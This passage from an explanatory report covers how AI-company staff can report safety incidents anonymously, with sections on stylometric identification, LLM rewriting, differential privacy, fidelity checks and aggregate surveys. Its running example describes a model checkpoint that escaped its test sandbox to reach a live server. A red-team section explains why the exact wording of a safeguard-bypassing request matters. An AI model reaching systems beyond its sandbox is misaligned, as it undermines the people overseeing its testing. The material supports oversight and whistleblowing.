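| Plain paraphrase | 37 | 29 |
| Neutral style, no profile | 24 | 23 |
| Guided by a profile | 26 | 21 |
| Guided by a profile, using a different model | 49 | 48 |

The profile-guided rewrites cut F1 by 61 per cent for the bloggers and 73 per cent for the reviewers, which Khan and colleagues summarise as 60 to 70 per cent. Most of that protection did not depend on the profile, since asking for a neutral style worked slightly better for the bloggers and slightly worse for the reviewers. On the blogs, the profile mainly helped the rewrites keep more of the original information.

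The choice of model made a much bigger difference. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, produced the text in the first three rewritten rows. When Khan and colleagues used MiniCPM3-4B, another small model that stayed closer to the original wording, F1 fell by only 26 and 38 per cent. The same method may not give the same protection with a different model.

These tests also had very few candidates and a classifier trained on large amounts of their writing, so they are more like an employer checking a shortlist than a stranger trying to identify who wrote a leaked text. The low scores show that rewriting made much of what this classifier had learned ineffective, but the tests didn't measure how well a frontier model would do if it could also reason about the facts in the text.

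Zhang and Zhang's SALA system first tries to identify the author of a news article. It then reviews its reasoning to find the features that contributed most to the match, and turns them into advice on what to change, such as varying the sentence length or replacing a favourite technical term. A language model rewrites the article following this advice, though a writer could also follow it by hand.

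When SALA checked articles against one target journalist, its F1 score fell from 0.827 to 0.762 after a plain paraphrase and to 0.561 after a guided rewrite. In the test without a fixed list of targets, the right journalist was in its top three for 15.6 per cent of the original articles, 3.5 per cent of the paraphrases and 1.2 per cent of the guided rewrites.

Guided rewriting worked clearly better than plain paraphrasing, but SALA both guided the rewriting and tested the result. Another system might identify the author from features that SALA did not measure. To use this method, an anonymous reporter would also need to run such an attack on their own draft, with enough of their earlier writing for the system to identify them.

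Another approach is to make a text resemble a group's writing. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called SEAMS that does this for student forum posts. A model first reduces a post to bullet points and an outline of its structure. A program then finds 20 posts in a similar style and divides them into five sets, keeping each student's posts in the same set. The model writes one version of the post for each set. The program then adds random noise to the average style and releases the version closest to the result.

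SEAMS made authors harder to identify for all three attack programs on all three collections of posts. But on posts from a large public university, simpler rewrites protected authors better. Students who compared rewrites of these posts judged that the SEAMS version sounded more like the original author 67 to 71 per cent of the time. That suits researchers who want realistic student writing, but a whistleblower would want to sound less like themselves. The method also needs many posts by other people, which an employee acting alone may not have.

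### What differential privacy guarantees

None of these methods comes with a guarantee. Differential privacy offers one, by adding controlled randomness and setting a mathematical limit on how much the output can reveal. A method that protects a whole document must satisfy this condition for every pair of texts A and B and every possible rewrite:

P(rewrite | text A) ≤ e^ε × P(rewrite | text B)

The privacy budget is written ε (epsilon). If ε is 0, any given rewrite is equally likely whatever the original said. A larger ε allows the rewrite to depend more on the original.

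The condition also limits the likelihood ratio an investigator can get from the rewrite. If one engineer would have written text A and another text B, the rewrite is at most e^ε times as likely to result from one text as from the other. With ε at 2.3, the limit is about 10, which is still enough to make one person the likely author in a pool of six. If the same person sent two reports, each rewritten with ε at 2.3, the combined limit would be about 100.

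DP-Prompt, a method that both Khan and colleagues and Li and colleagues used for comparison, applies this idea to paraphrasing. A language model chooses each token by giving every possible token a score. DP-Prompt can clip the scores to a fixed range, so that no original text can push any token's score too high or too low. The model then picks a token at random, favouring those with higher scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. For a rewrite of n tokens, the total budget is:

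ε = n × 2B / T

Here B is the width of the permitted range of scores and T is the temperature.

The engineer's 600-word report has about 800 tokens. To keep its total budget at 2.3, B/T would have to be about 0.0014. At every step, the model's most probable token would then be only 0.14 per cent more likely than its least probable one, and the output would be almost random words. This happens because the guarantee limits what the rewrite reveals about the whole original text. A strong guarantee of this kind would hide both the author and the reported hazard, that a model reached a live server.

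In practice, researchers use much larger budgets. Khan and colleagues tested DP-Prompt on the bloggers with ε set to 25, 100 and 250. Even if 25 were the budget for a whole post, it would allow a likelihood ratio of up to 72 billion, more than enough to single out one person on Earth. At 25, F1 fell from 66 to 7, but the text was unreadable. The formal limit was far too loose to explain that drop, which came from destroying the text. At 100, the text was still much less fluent than the original, and F1 was 58.

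With a large privacy budget, the formal guarantee promises little protection, so the method needs testing like any other. A rewrite may still be safe, because the guarantee describes only the worst case. Versions without clipping have no guarantee. Li and colleagues ran DP-Prompt without clipping, as its developers did in their main experiments. Khan and colleagues also tested a version without clipping, which they labelled "Quasi-DP".

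The differentially private method on which SEAMS builds has a guarantee that covers the people whose texts serve as examples, but not the person whose text the model is rewriting. Li and colleagues changed that method and claim no formal guarantee for SEAMS. Anyone offered a "differentially private" rewriting tool should therefore ask whose text it protects and how large ε is for the whole document. Even a very small ε doesn't prevent someone from identifying the writer through access logs or a copy of the original draft.

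### Texts that an AI has drafted

An employee could have a model write the whole report from a few notes. One result from Desai and colleagues seems to suggest that this would hide the employee's identity very well. A commercial detector, Pangram 4.1, labelled 770 of their 1,559 public peer reviews as AI-generated. The six models they tested named the human reviewer for only 1 to 4 per cent of these. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 3.5 per cent of the reviews labelled AI-generated, 24 per cent of those labelled mixed and 45 per cent of those labelled human.

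These figures compare different reviewers, and the models may have less information about those who have AI write their reviews. Those reviewers may also have relied on AI to judge the paper. If a reviewer uploaded a paper and submitted whatever the AI wrote, the objections weren't the reviewer's own, so nothing in the review could identify the reviewer except perhaps a request to cite their work.

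The models may also have stopped looking for a human author once they detected AI prose. In a separate check that included 500 public reviews, about half of Fable 5.2's replies that named no one attributed the review wholly or partly to AI. An investigator could instruct the model to ignore the AI wording and consider who had supplied the ideas.

The paraphrasing experiment is a better test because it compares the same reviews before and after a model rewrote them. Among public reviews that Pangram had not labelled AI-generated, Opus 5.5 named the author of 36 per cent of the originals and 25 per cent of the rewrites. Argon's figures were 39 and 25 per cent. Both models identified authors about ten times as often from these rewrites as from reviews that Pangram had labelled AI-generated. The low rate for AI-generated reviews is therefore weak evidence about reports in which AI supplies only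 the wording.

The results for papers are similar, although the numbers are small. Fable 5.2 identified an author for four of the 30 papers labelled AI-generated (13 per cent). A paper's experiments can reveal which research group it came from even if AI wrote every sentence.

In another test by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 recognised the human ideas in 99 per cent of documents that combined them with AI wording. That does not identify the person, but it shows that AI wording does not always hide their contribution. If the engineer types five facts about Tuesday's run and a model turns them into 600 words, an investigator can still read those facts in the report.

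### An investigator who knows about the rewriting

Most of these experiments tested rewritten text against identification systems that were not adjusted for rewriting. An adaptive attacker knows which defence the writer used and adjusts the identification method to counter it. An employer could easily do this, especially if it recommends a particular rewriting tool to its staff.

Khan and colleagues simulated this by retraining their classifier on rewritten reviews. The classifier's F1 score had been 77 on the original reviews and 21 on the rewrites. Retraining raised its score on the rewrites to 35. Rewriting still helped to hide the reviewers' identities, but it reduced F1 by 55 per cent instead of the headline 73 per cent.

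The classifier could regain this accuracy only because the rewrites still differed from author to author. Some of these differences may be traces of style and others content, such as the kinds of places a person reviews. An employer could try something similar by using the same tool to rewrite samples of each employee's messages and comparing the results with the report.

It is unclear how much of the protection in these experiments would remain if an investigator prepared for rewritten text. Zhang and Zhang did not test an attacker who adapts to the rewriting. Desai and colleagues gave the models in their paraphrasing experiment the same instructions for originals and rewrites, and the attack programs that Li and colleagues used compared rewrites with ordinary posts.

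An adaptive investigator might also try to work out which company's chatbot the writer used. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon identified the right company for at least about 98 per cent of stories, news articles and opinion pieces generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Rewrites of human texts may be harder to trace, since they contain fewer of the model's own choices. If the method worked on a report, and records showed that only five of 20 suspects used that company's chatbot, the investigator might narrow the list to those five. This could wrongly exclude the writer, who might use one chatbot at work and another at home.

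Many employees use chatbots for everyday writing, so the use of AI to rewrite a report is, on its own, weak evidence that a particular person wrote it. A report disguised this way might have stood out in 2012, but now it reads like normal office prose.

A rewrite that hides the author from the models of December 2026 may not work against those of 2028. The writer has to choose a defence on the day of the report, but a recipient who keeps the text can try again with every new model.

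### Removing facts as well as style

Even perfect rewriting would remove only the style evidence. In the earlier example of the six people who opened Tuesday's results, a strong style match made the engineer 99 per cent likely to be the author. Perfect rewriting would reduce that probability to one in six, or 17 per cent, but the employer would still have a list of six people. If only one person had opened the results, rewriting would not hide the author.

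Lermen and colleagues showed in their matching experiments that facts alone can identify people, so a writer who wants to reduce this risk has to change the report's content.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, developed a method for finding such clues. It repeats an attack and a repair:

1. One language model reads the text and guesses personal details about the author, explaining which clues it used.
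2. A second model removes those clues or makes them more general.
3. The first model attacks the new version, without seeing the earlier ones.
4. The process stops when the first model can no longer guess the details, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The details were age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. Staab and colleagues did not study writing style or test whether anyone could name the authors.

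They tried the method on the comments of 426 Reddit users. GPT-4 guessed 87 per cent of the labelled details correctly from the original comments. A commercial Microsoft tool that masks words such as names and places reduced this to 66 per cent. With GPT-4 in both roles, the loop reduced it to 45 per cent after three rounds and 42 per cent after five.

The loop hid precise facts better than general ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 could still guess the author's country 46 per cent of the time, but it guessed the city only 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent after the Microsoft tool. This is encouraging for anonymous reporters, since precise facts usually narrow the list of possible authors most.

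The rewriting worked better when GPT-4 saw the attack's guesses. Without them, five rounds of rewriting protected people less than two rounds of the full loop. Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing, barely reduced the number of correct guesses. A reworded sentence can still reveal a city if it describes an event that happened there.

In the incident report, the loop might change "Tuesday's run" to "a recent run" and leave out that the model reached the server twice. Each change makes the report harder to trace, but may also make it less useful to investigators. The attacking model also has no information about who opened which file, so it could miss a harmless-looking number that appeared in only one engineer's spreadsheet. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that a text may not be anonymous to an attacker who is more capable or has more background knowledge, and an employer has a great deal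 of it.

The engineer has more information about this risk than a general-purpose model does. Before sending the report, the engineer can consider how many colleagues knew each fact and who has already heard the engineer talk about it. A model may still help by pointing out clues that the engineer overlooks because they seem ordinary.

### Where the draft goes

A writer who uses a model to rewrite a report must give it the original, which has all the style and content cues the writer wants to hide. If the model is hosted, the writer sends that text to the provider, usually through an account linked to a name, an email address or a payment card. The provider's records may connect that account to a draft of the report. Anyone who obtained both the draft and the rewritten report could match them by their facts, however well the model had changed the style.

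The danger is greatest with a model that the employer runs or pays for. The company may be able to read the conversation, or at least see who used the system shortly before the report arrived. Such records would be much stronger evidence of authorship than any stylometric score. Staff at AI developers may face this danger even on a personal account, because the chatbot they use may be their employer's own product. An OpenAI engineer who pastes a complaint about OpenAI into ChatGPT, for example, sends it to OpenAI. If the engineer uses another company's chatbot instead, the draft may contain secrets that they have no right to share with that company.

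Model providers make different promises about how they handle customers' texts. Desai and colleagues used paid services whose terms exclude customers' texts from training, and ran DeepSeek only through hosts that retain no data. A provider that promises not to train on a text may still store it, so a reporter who relies on a hosted model needs to know how long the provider keeps conversations, who can read them and whether a court could order their disclosure.

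A local model runs on the writer's own computer, so no provider receives the draft. Staab and colleagues recommend open models partly for this reason. In their tests, Llama 3.1 70B balanced privacy and usefulness almost as well as GPT-4, and all the local models did better than the Microsoft tool. A model of that size needs a powerful machine, but Llama 3.2 3B, which Khan and colleagues used, can run on an ordinary laptop. However, Khan and colleagues' poorer results with MiniCPM3-4B show that a small model may leave much of the style intact. Dilworth also mentions a translator that works offline and can repeat a round trip several times, although Brennan and colleagues' results give little reason to rely on translation alone.

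Local rewriting protects the draft only if the computer is private too. A work laptop may record which programs the engineer installs, back up files automatically or send screenshots to the security department. On a personal device, the remaining risks are saved drafts and the model's chat history, which the engineer can delete.

A writer can also disguise their style without using a model, by listing the facts and writing a new text from the list in short, plain sentences. Brennan and colleagues' participants defeated the programs of 2012 with little effort, but those programs mostly measured style. Current models also use the text's content, so disguising the style by hand may protect the writer less today.

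## What rewriting costs in accuracy, detail and credibility

A rewritten report can hide its author but leave the investigator unable to work out what happened. Fidelity is how closely a rewritten or summarised report matches the facts, certainty and detail of the original. A language model usually keeps the gist of a text, but a safety investigation may depend on a single number or a single "not". The most common measure of fidelity can miss a change to either.

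### A rewriting tool for whistleblowers

Staufer, Pallas and Berendt (2024), in *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle*, built a tool for people who report wrongdoing. It works in three steps:

1. A program rates how much each word might reveal. By default, names, places and dates are of high concern, misspelled or unexpected words are of medium concern, and ordinary nouns and adjectives are only potentially concerning. The writer can change any rating.
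2. The program removes or blurs the riskier words. It might replace "car" with "vehicle", a person's name with "certain person" and "he" with "somebody".
3. A language model turns the resulting fragments into fluent sentences in a neutral style.

The writer sets the final ratings because a program lacks the necessary background. Staufer and colleagues invent an example in which an employee reports that a manager poured a toxin into a sink "after our group meeting". That phrase limits the possible writers to about five people, or to one if only one stayed behind. It may reveal more about the writer than the manager's name does. Staufer and colleagues also give a version in which somebody poured a liquid into a receptacle on some date. This version protects everyone, but neither the company nor a court would follow it up.

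They tested the tool's default ratings on texts by 62 film reviewers. A classifier's accuracy at naming the reviewer fell from 99 to 31 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for guessing. They also say in their summary that the method preserves up to 73.1 per cent of the original meaning, but that figure and the fall to 31 per cent come from different settings, so a writer could not have had both. The larger of two language models gave the most protection, on its most random setting, while the smaller kept the most meaning, on its least random setting.

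The language model also invented facts. Of 127 rewritten rulings from the European Court of Human Rights, 43 per cent contained article numbers that were not in the original, 20 per cent contained new dates and 5 per cent named new people. The original testimony from a US tax investigation describes officials changing an approval of charges to "a declination", a decision not to prosecute. In the rewrite, they "defer the approval", which sounds like a postponement. The rewrite also replaced "DOJ Tax", the office that made the decision, with "proper noun".

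This tool's rates of invented facts are a poor guide to current models. It used versions of Google's FLAN-T5 with at most 3 billion parameters and extra training in paraphrasing, which newer models have superseded. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues, 2024) used Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B for similar work without extra training, and the paraphrasing experiments of 2026 used Gemini 4.

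### How a high similarity score can hide a changed fact

The figure of 73.1 per cent is not a share of the facts. It is a cosine similarity of 0.731, the usual automatic measure of fidelity. A program converts the original and the rewrite into embeddings, a and b, and measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Identical texts score 1. Staufer and colleagues warn that a score below 1 has no direct interpretation and is useful only for comparing methods.

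A high similarity score mainly shows that two texts are about the same subject. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the standard definition of similarity rests mostly on topic and leaves out negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about a grant programme, where funding "may be available" in one and "may very well be available" in the other. They scored 0.96. Negating one of them raised the score to 0.98. By this measure, a rewrite that denied the original claim was closer to it than one that slightly strengthened it.

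Numbers can disappear in the same way. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15 per cent of a company. Each question had two possible answers that differed only in the number, such as 20 and 5 per cent. The models rated the right answer closer to the question 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. MPNet, from the same family as the model that Staufer and colleagues used to score their rewrites, ranged from 50 to 55 per cent depending on how the number was written. Comparing a number with a threshold is harder than noticing that it has changed, but these results give little reason to trust an embedding to distinguish two connections from twenty.

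Khan and colleagues add that similarity can stay high when a rewrite drops rare words such as names and technical terms. On blog posts, their differentially private rewrites with ε at 100 had an average similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.70 for rewrites guided by a profile of the author's style. Yet in the sample they print, the private version reduces a post with several topics to one sentence about blog design. The profile-guided version keeps more of the post, although it changes an article on "human stupidity" to one on "human behavior patterns".

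To catch such losses, they also use a measure that gives more weight to rare words:

loss = Σ IDF(t) × P(t) × log(P(t) / Q(t))

P(t) is the word t's share of the original, Q(t) is its share of the rewrite, and IDF(t) is larger for rarer words. The measure would register a missing server address. But dropping "not" would barely change the total because the word is so common, and the measure counts a correct synonym as a loss.

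Changes in certainty are easy to overlook because the sentence still reads well. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models edit 86 student essays on self-driving cars. One student wrote that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion, which now contradicted the reason given for it, and dropped "perhaps". The models were also given an expert's comments on each essay, which may have encouraged larger changes, and all three were small by current standards. Even so, a model may change the content of a text when told to leave it alone.

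### Checking a rewrite claim by claim

An entailment test checks whether one statement follows from another, and it works best in both directions. Checking that the rewrite follows from the original catches additions, and checking that the original follows from the rewrite catches omissions. If the original says "the model reached a live server twice", then "the model reached a live server" is accurate but omits the number, while "the model attacked a live server" adds a claim that the original doesn't support. A language model can run the test, but it can make mistakes.

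A question-answering test checks whether a reader can still get the right answers from the rewrite. Someone writes questions based on the original report, such as how many times the model connected and whether anyone has confirmed the cause. A person or a model then answers them using only the rewrite. The test catches a changed number only if a question asks about it.

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) used a language model to split each original text into single claims and score how well the altered text supported each one. Three of the researchers also scored 580 claims by hand. The model's scores correlated with theirs at above 0.9, compared with about 0.8 for a measure of shared wording.

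People can also rate fidelity directly. Two raters who worked with Pilán and colleagues agreed on 93 per cent of their judgements about whether a replacement was true. They sometimes disagreed over vague wording, such as "late evening" for 7.30 p.m. For an anonymous report, the best rater is the writer, who saw the events and can compare every number, negation and expression of doubt with the original. Such checks do find errors. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people who edited AI-generated drafts reported correcting facts in about 31 per cent of them. A model had composed those drafts, so the rate could be quite different for rewrites of a finished report.

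### Deleting details or making them broader

Pilán and colleagues tried to remove identifying details without making the text false. In their method, INTACT, a language model suggests five replacements for each detail, ordered from specific to general. For "Catholic", the list runs from "Christian" to "believer in a particular faith". The model then acts as an attacker, reading the whole altered document and making five guesses at the original wording. INTACT keeps the most specific replacement that prevents the attacker from guessing the original. If none of the five does, it uses a label such as "organisation". It replaces names with numbered labels, such as "PERSON 1", so a reader can still follow who did what.

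The researchers applied INTACT to court rulings, checked 600 replacements by hand and judged 93 per cent of them true. They also checked Presidio, Microsoft's privacy software, using a setting in which a model replaces details with invented ones of the same type. They judged only 20 per cent of its replacements true. For example, Turkish and Polish defendants became Brazilian and Canadian.

This difference barely showed in a similarity score that runs from 0 to 100 and gives more weight to informative phrases. INTACT scored 88.5 and Presidio 85.8. Deleting every marked detail still scored 77.7, because most of each document stayed the same. Anyone choosing a tool by that score could easily pick one that falsifies a report.

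INTACT's replacements raised the risk of re-identification by less than one percentage point compared with deleting the details. However, that test measured the risk to the people the rulings describe, and INTACT does nothing to disguise writing style. About 15 per cent of its replacements were true but no more general than the original, as when "unemployed" became "out of work".

Commercial redaction software usually deletes names and other standard identifiers, which can leave most of the story. Xin and colleagues measured how much of the original information an attacker could find in redacted medical records. The attacker knew three facts about a patient, worded differently from the record, and used them to search for that patient's record. To test how useful the records remained, the researchers had a language model answer medical exam questions with the help of each version of the records.

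| Version of the record | Information exposed | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 69% |
| Microsoft's Azure redaction tool | 74% | 67% |
| Anonymised and paraphrased by GPT-4o | 67% | 67% |
| Repeated attack and repair | 47% | 62% |
| Differentially private, ε = 1,024 | 10% | 42% |
| No record at all | n/a | 44% |

Azure's tool removed the identifiers but left medical history, social habits and test results, so it reduced exposure by only 11 percentage points. In an incident report, similar software might delete a colleague's name but leave the sentence about what the engineer was doing with that colleague's files. Staab and colleagues' method, which repeatedly attacks and repairs the text, protected patients better but reduced accuracy by seven points.

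The model answered fewer questions correctly with the differentially private records than with no record. The researchers made these records by training GPT-2, a model from 2019, on the originals, adding random noise during training, and having it write new ones. One record described an examination with no abnormalities and then listed widespread tenderness and a mass in the abdomen. A newer model might write more coherent records, but an investigator with a garbled safety report could lose time on an event that never happened.

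### One incident report at three levels

A short version of the engineer's incident report might read:

> Tuesday's run touched a real host twice, and as far as I can tell nobody upstream knows. It was checkpoint 41b, started at 14:05 with the prompt "Find and fix the failing service". The log has "ALLOW 203.0.113.7 count=2" on a box that should have been offline. I only saw it because I was rerunning Priya's config after our stand-up. I think the sandbox rule was off, but I haven't confirmed that. The release summary doesn't mention any of it.

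A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, and a sandbox is an isolated environment for testing it. If the engineer changes only the style, the report becomes:

> A test of checkpoint 41b that began at 14:05 on Tuesday connected twice to a live outside server. Management does not appear to know. The prompt was "Find and fix the failing service". The log contains the line "ALLOW 203.0.113.7 count=2", although the machine was meant to be offline. The writer noticed this while rerunning Priya's configuration after a team meeting. The sandbox rule may have been off, but this is unconfirmed. The release summary omits the episode.

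With broader details as well, it becomes:

> During a test this month, a recent version of the model connected more than once to a live outside server, although the machine was meant to be offline. The model's prompt was to repair a fault, and a network log recorded the connections. A safety setting may have been off, but this is unconfirmed. The release summary omits the episode, and management does not appear to know about it.

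A summary might keep only this:

> A model connected to a live outside server during a test that should have run offline. The cause is unconfirmed, and the release summary omits the episode.

The table shows what happens to the facts an investigator would want, and to one that mostly matters to someone looking for the writer.

| Fact | Style changed | Details generalised | Summary only | Could it identify the writer? |
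|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Kept | Month only | Lost | Yes, six people opened Tuesday's results |
| Model version | Kept | "Recent version" | Lost | Yes, if few people use 41b |
| Exact prompt | Kept | Purpose only | Lost | Yes, if the engineer wrote it |
| Log line | Kept | Only that a log exists | Lost | Yes, if few people opened the log |
| Certainty about the cause | Kept | Kept | Kept, without the suspected cause | Unlikely |
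| Certainty about what management knows | Kept | Kept | Lost | Unlikely |
| How the writer found out | Kept | Lost | Lost | Yes, probably only one person was rerunning Priya's configuration |

The first rewrite hides the engineer's phrasing but keeps the sentence about Priya's configuration, which identifies the engineer better than any stylistic habit. An investigator hardly needs that sentence, and replacing it with "the writer saw the log directly" would keep the useful information that the report is first-hand. The time and the log line are harder to leave out because they show an investigator where to find the evidence.

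Generalising the details protects the engineer mainly until someone confirms the report. An investigator would check it by searching the month's network logs for unexpected connections. Finding them would lead the investigator to Tuesday's run, and then to the six people who opened the results. If the search finds nothing, the investigator may close the case for lack of information. The broader version still hides the details from managers who read the report but never search the logs.

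All three rewrites are true, because everything in them follows from the original. But if a model changed "may have been off" to "was off", the rewrite could be false, and the company might repair the sandbox rule and stop looking for the real cause.

### Exact wording in red-team findings

The contractor's red-team finding is harder to rewrite because the wording of the request is part of the evidence. The developer has to reproduce the result before closing the gap in the model's safeguards. Pilán and colleagues note that changes to a prompt considerably affect a model's output, so a paraphrase of the contractor's request may fail to get past the safeguards, even if it means the same to a person.

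Such a failure is hard to interpret because a model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt. Suppose the original request works one time in five. If the developer tries it 20 times, the probability that every attempt fails is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. If a paraphrase works only one time in 50, that probability is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. The developer would then probably conclude that the gap doesn't exist. A finding therefore needs the exact request and response, the model version, the settings, and the number of attempts and successes.

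The contractor can rewrite the commentary and leave the transcripts unchanged, but the contractor's requests in them may still contain characteristic phrasing. To avoid this, the contractor can reword the request, run the test again and submit the new transcript if the reworded request also works. The evidence is then exact, and the request is no longer in the contractor's own wording. But the contractor needs continued access to the model, and the new test may leave another log entry under the contractor's account.

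The contractor should also be the one to judge how serious the gap is. Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI-generated reviews of conference papers gave scores a full point higher on average than human reviews of the same papers. Rating security gaps is a different task, but a model that drafts the whole finding might similarly make the problem seem milder than the contractor believes it is.

### Whether investigators and courts would accept a rewritten report

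Investigators may trust a report less if it reads as if AI wrote it, though how much less is uncertain. The style alone may not make them suspicious, but a mistake probably would. If the report cites a log entry that doesn't exist, they may doubt the rest of it, and without a two-way channel the writer can't explain that a model introduced the error.

Rewriting can also remove signs that the writer saw the events personally. When Abdulhai and colleagues told models to make only minimal edits, the models still cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent. If "I saw the log" becomes "the log showed", the investigator can't tell whether the writer read the log or heard about it from someone else. The writer can restore this information without returning to their original style by stating which facts they observed and which they inferred. A note that AI reworded the report and that the writer checked every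 fact would also explain the impersonal tone.

Staufer and colleagues conclude that deciding how specific a rewritten report must be for legal action requires knowing much more about the case. If the report only has to start an investigation, its exact wording may matter little, because investigators can use the logs to prove what happened. Wording matters more when the report itself is evidence. US federal courts, for example, generally require anyone who wants to prove what a document said to produce the original, so a paraphrased log line is a poor substitute for the log.

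The engineer may also have to defend the report's wording later. An employee who suffers retaliation might give up anonymity to claim legal protection, which in California requires reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a serious danger or a violation. If a model had changed "I think the sandbox rule was off" to "the company disabled the sandbox", the employer's lawyers could argue that the engineer had no reasonable grounds for the claim. The original draft would show what the engineer meant, but anyone who found it could use it to identify the engineer. An engineer who checks the rewrite for such changes before sending it would not need to keep the draft for this purpose.

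## Aggregation, fixed forms and intermediaries

Rewriting a report to disguise its style leaves the work and the risk with the reporter. The operator of a reporting channel can instead keep the original words from anyone who might try to identify the reporter. It can publish only totals, replace the text box with a fixed set of choices, or have someone outside the company read the report and pass on its substance. These measures remove most style cues, but content cues often remain, and someone may still have to read the original.

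### Minimum group sizes and subtraction

Most staff surveys have a minimum group size, often five or ten. If fewer people answer, the system shows no result for that group, so the manager of a team of four can't work out who disagreed.

The rule can fail when groups overlap. Suppose 12 testers rate how safe it is to raise concerns, from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). The minimum group size is five, and managers can filter the dashboard results by location.

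| Group | People | Average rating | Sum of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All testers | 12 | 3.50 | 42 |
| Testers in California | 11 | 3.73 | 41 |

The twelfth tester works in London. Subtracting 41 from 42 shows that this person answered 1, even though both groups have more than twice the minimum number of people. Filters for seniority, age and length of service create many more pairs of groups like this. A manager could also compare results from before and after someone left the team, though colleagues may have changed their answers in between.

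The operator can prevent this by fixing the groups in advance so that no two differ by only a few people, or by withholding any result that could be combined with an earlier one to work out those few people's answers by subtraction. But a minimum group size gives no protection when everyone gives the same answer. If all six members of a team answer 1, the average reveals every answer.

Aggregation leaves small teams without results of their own. At an AI company, a team of four may run the most dangerous tests, and if its members were afraid to speak up, the average for a department of 200 would barely show it.

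### Adding noise to the totals

Differential privacy works much better for counts than for single reports, which it ruins when the guarantee is strong. One person can change the number of people who answered "yes" by at most one, so a little random noise is enough to hide that person's answer. Changing one person's answer can make any published result at most e^ε times as likely, which is the same form of guarantee as for a rewritten text.

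The usual method adds a random number z to the true count. Small values of z are the most likely, and the chance that the noise exceeds t people in either direction is:

P(|z| > t) = e^(−εt)

Setting this to 5 per cent gives t = ln(20)/ε, or about 3/ε. This does not depend on the size of the group, so the same noise that obscures a team's result barely affects a company's.

| ε | Highest likelihood ratio | Noise, 95% of the time | Team of 10 | Company of 2,000 |
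|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | up to 3 people either way | ±30 points | ±0.15 points |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | up to 30 people either way | useless | ±1.5 points |

When ε is 1 and seven of ten people on a team feel safe, the reported number could easily be four or ten. In a company where 1,400 of 2,000 people feel safe, the reported number would usually be between 1,397 and 1,403.

Noise also makes it harder to infer one person's answer by subtracting one count from another. Suppose the dashboard publishes two counts of testers who feel safe, one for all testers and one for those in California, and adds separate noise to each. Only the first count includes the London tester. A manager who thought it 50 per cent likely that this tester felt unsafe could become at most 73 per cent sure after seeing both counts.

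However, every published result uses up some of the privacy budget. Twenty questions at ε = 1 each give a total ε of 20 and a likelihood ratio of up to about 485 million. To keep the total at 1, each question must have an ε of 0.05, which raises the noise to about 60 people either way, still only three percentage points in a company of 2,000.

The operator still holds the true answers, so noise in the totals protects staff only from readers of the results. Hard garbling, which the Bangladeshi survey used, changes some answers before the system records them. It doesn't give the same guarantee, because a recorded "no" can only come from a real "no". But if a fifth of the "no" answers are switched, someone who answered "yes" is only five times as likely to have a "yes" recorded as someone who answered "no".

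Both methods hide rare events. If one employee in 2,000 ticks "I saw a test reach a live server", a count with noise added at ε = 1 could easily come out as zero or three, and the company couldn't tell whether there was one witness or none. Totals can show that staff are afraid to report, but the engineer needs another channel to report Tuesday's run.

### Comments and summaries of comments

A group-size rule works by merging answers into one number, so it cannot protect the wording of comments, which can't be merged this way. A dashboard with 12 comments from 12 testers still shows 12 separate pieces of writing. Some operators set a higher minimum for comments than for ratings, which makes the candidate pool larger but leaves the text unchanged.

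The operator can have a language model summarise the comments instead. The survey answer "Honestly the launch reviews feel like theatre ; we sign what is already decided" might become "Some staff feel that launch reviews come too late to affect decisions." This removes the word "theatre" and the space before the semicolon. A manager who reads only the summary can't compare the original comment's style with anyone's messages.

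The complaint may still point to the writer. If only three people in the group sign off launch reviews, the summary narrows the candidates to three. A model may also liven up the summary by quoting a striking phrase. A manager who can request summaries for any group can use subtraction again. If the complaint appears in the summary for all testers but not in the one for California, it probably came from London.

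The operator can reduce these risks by forbidding quotations, fixing the groups, and including a theme only if at least five people raised it. Without that minimum, a model might attribute one person's complaint to "some staff" and exaggerate the support for it. But the minimum would also exclude a report that a model had reached a live server if only one person mentioned it. It would be better to have someone outside the management line read every comment for serious hazards before the model summarises the rest. Staff must be able to trust this person, who would see their original wording.

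### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

American aviation has relied on such readers for 50 years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but the warning had not reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in 1976.

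The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) handles a report in four steps:

1. **Submission.** A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker fills in a form with a name, contact details and an account of the event.
2. **Analysis.** Analysts with aviation experience read the report, look for urgent hazards, and may telephone the reporter with questions.
3. **Removal of identifying details.** NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as dated proof of submission. The analysts remove the names of people and companies, and generalise or delete dates, times and other revealing details.
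4. **Release.** Selected reports enter a public database, which gives the month of the event and a six-hour block instead of the exact time.

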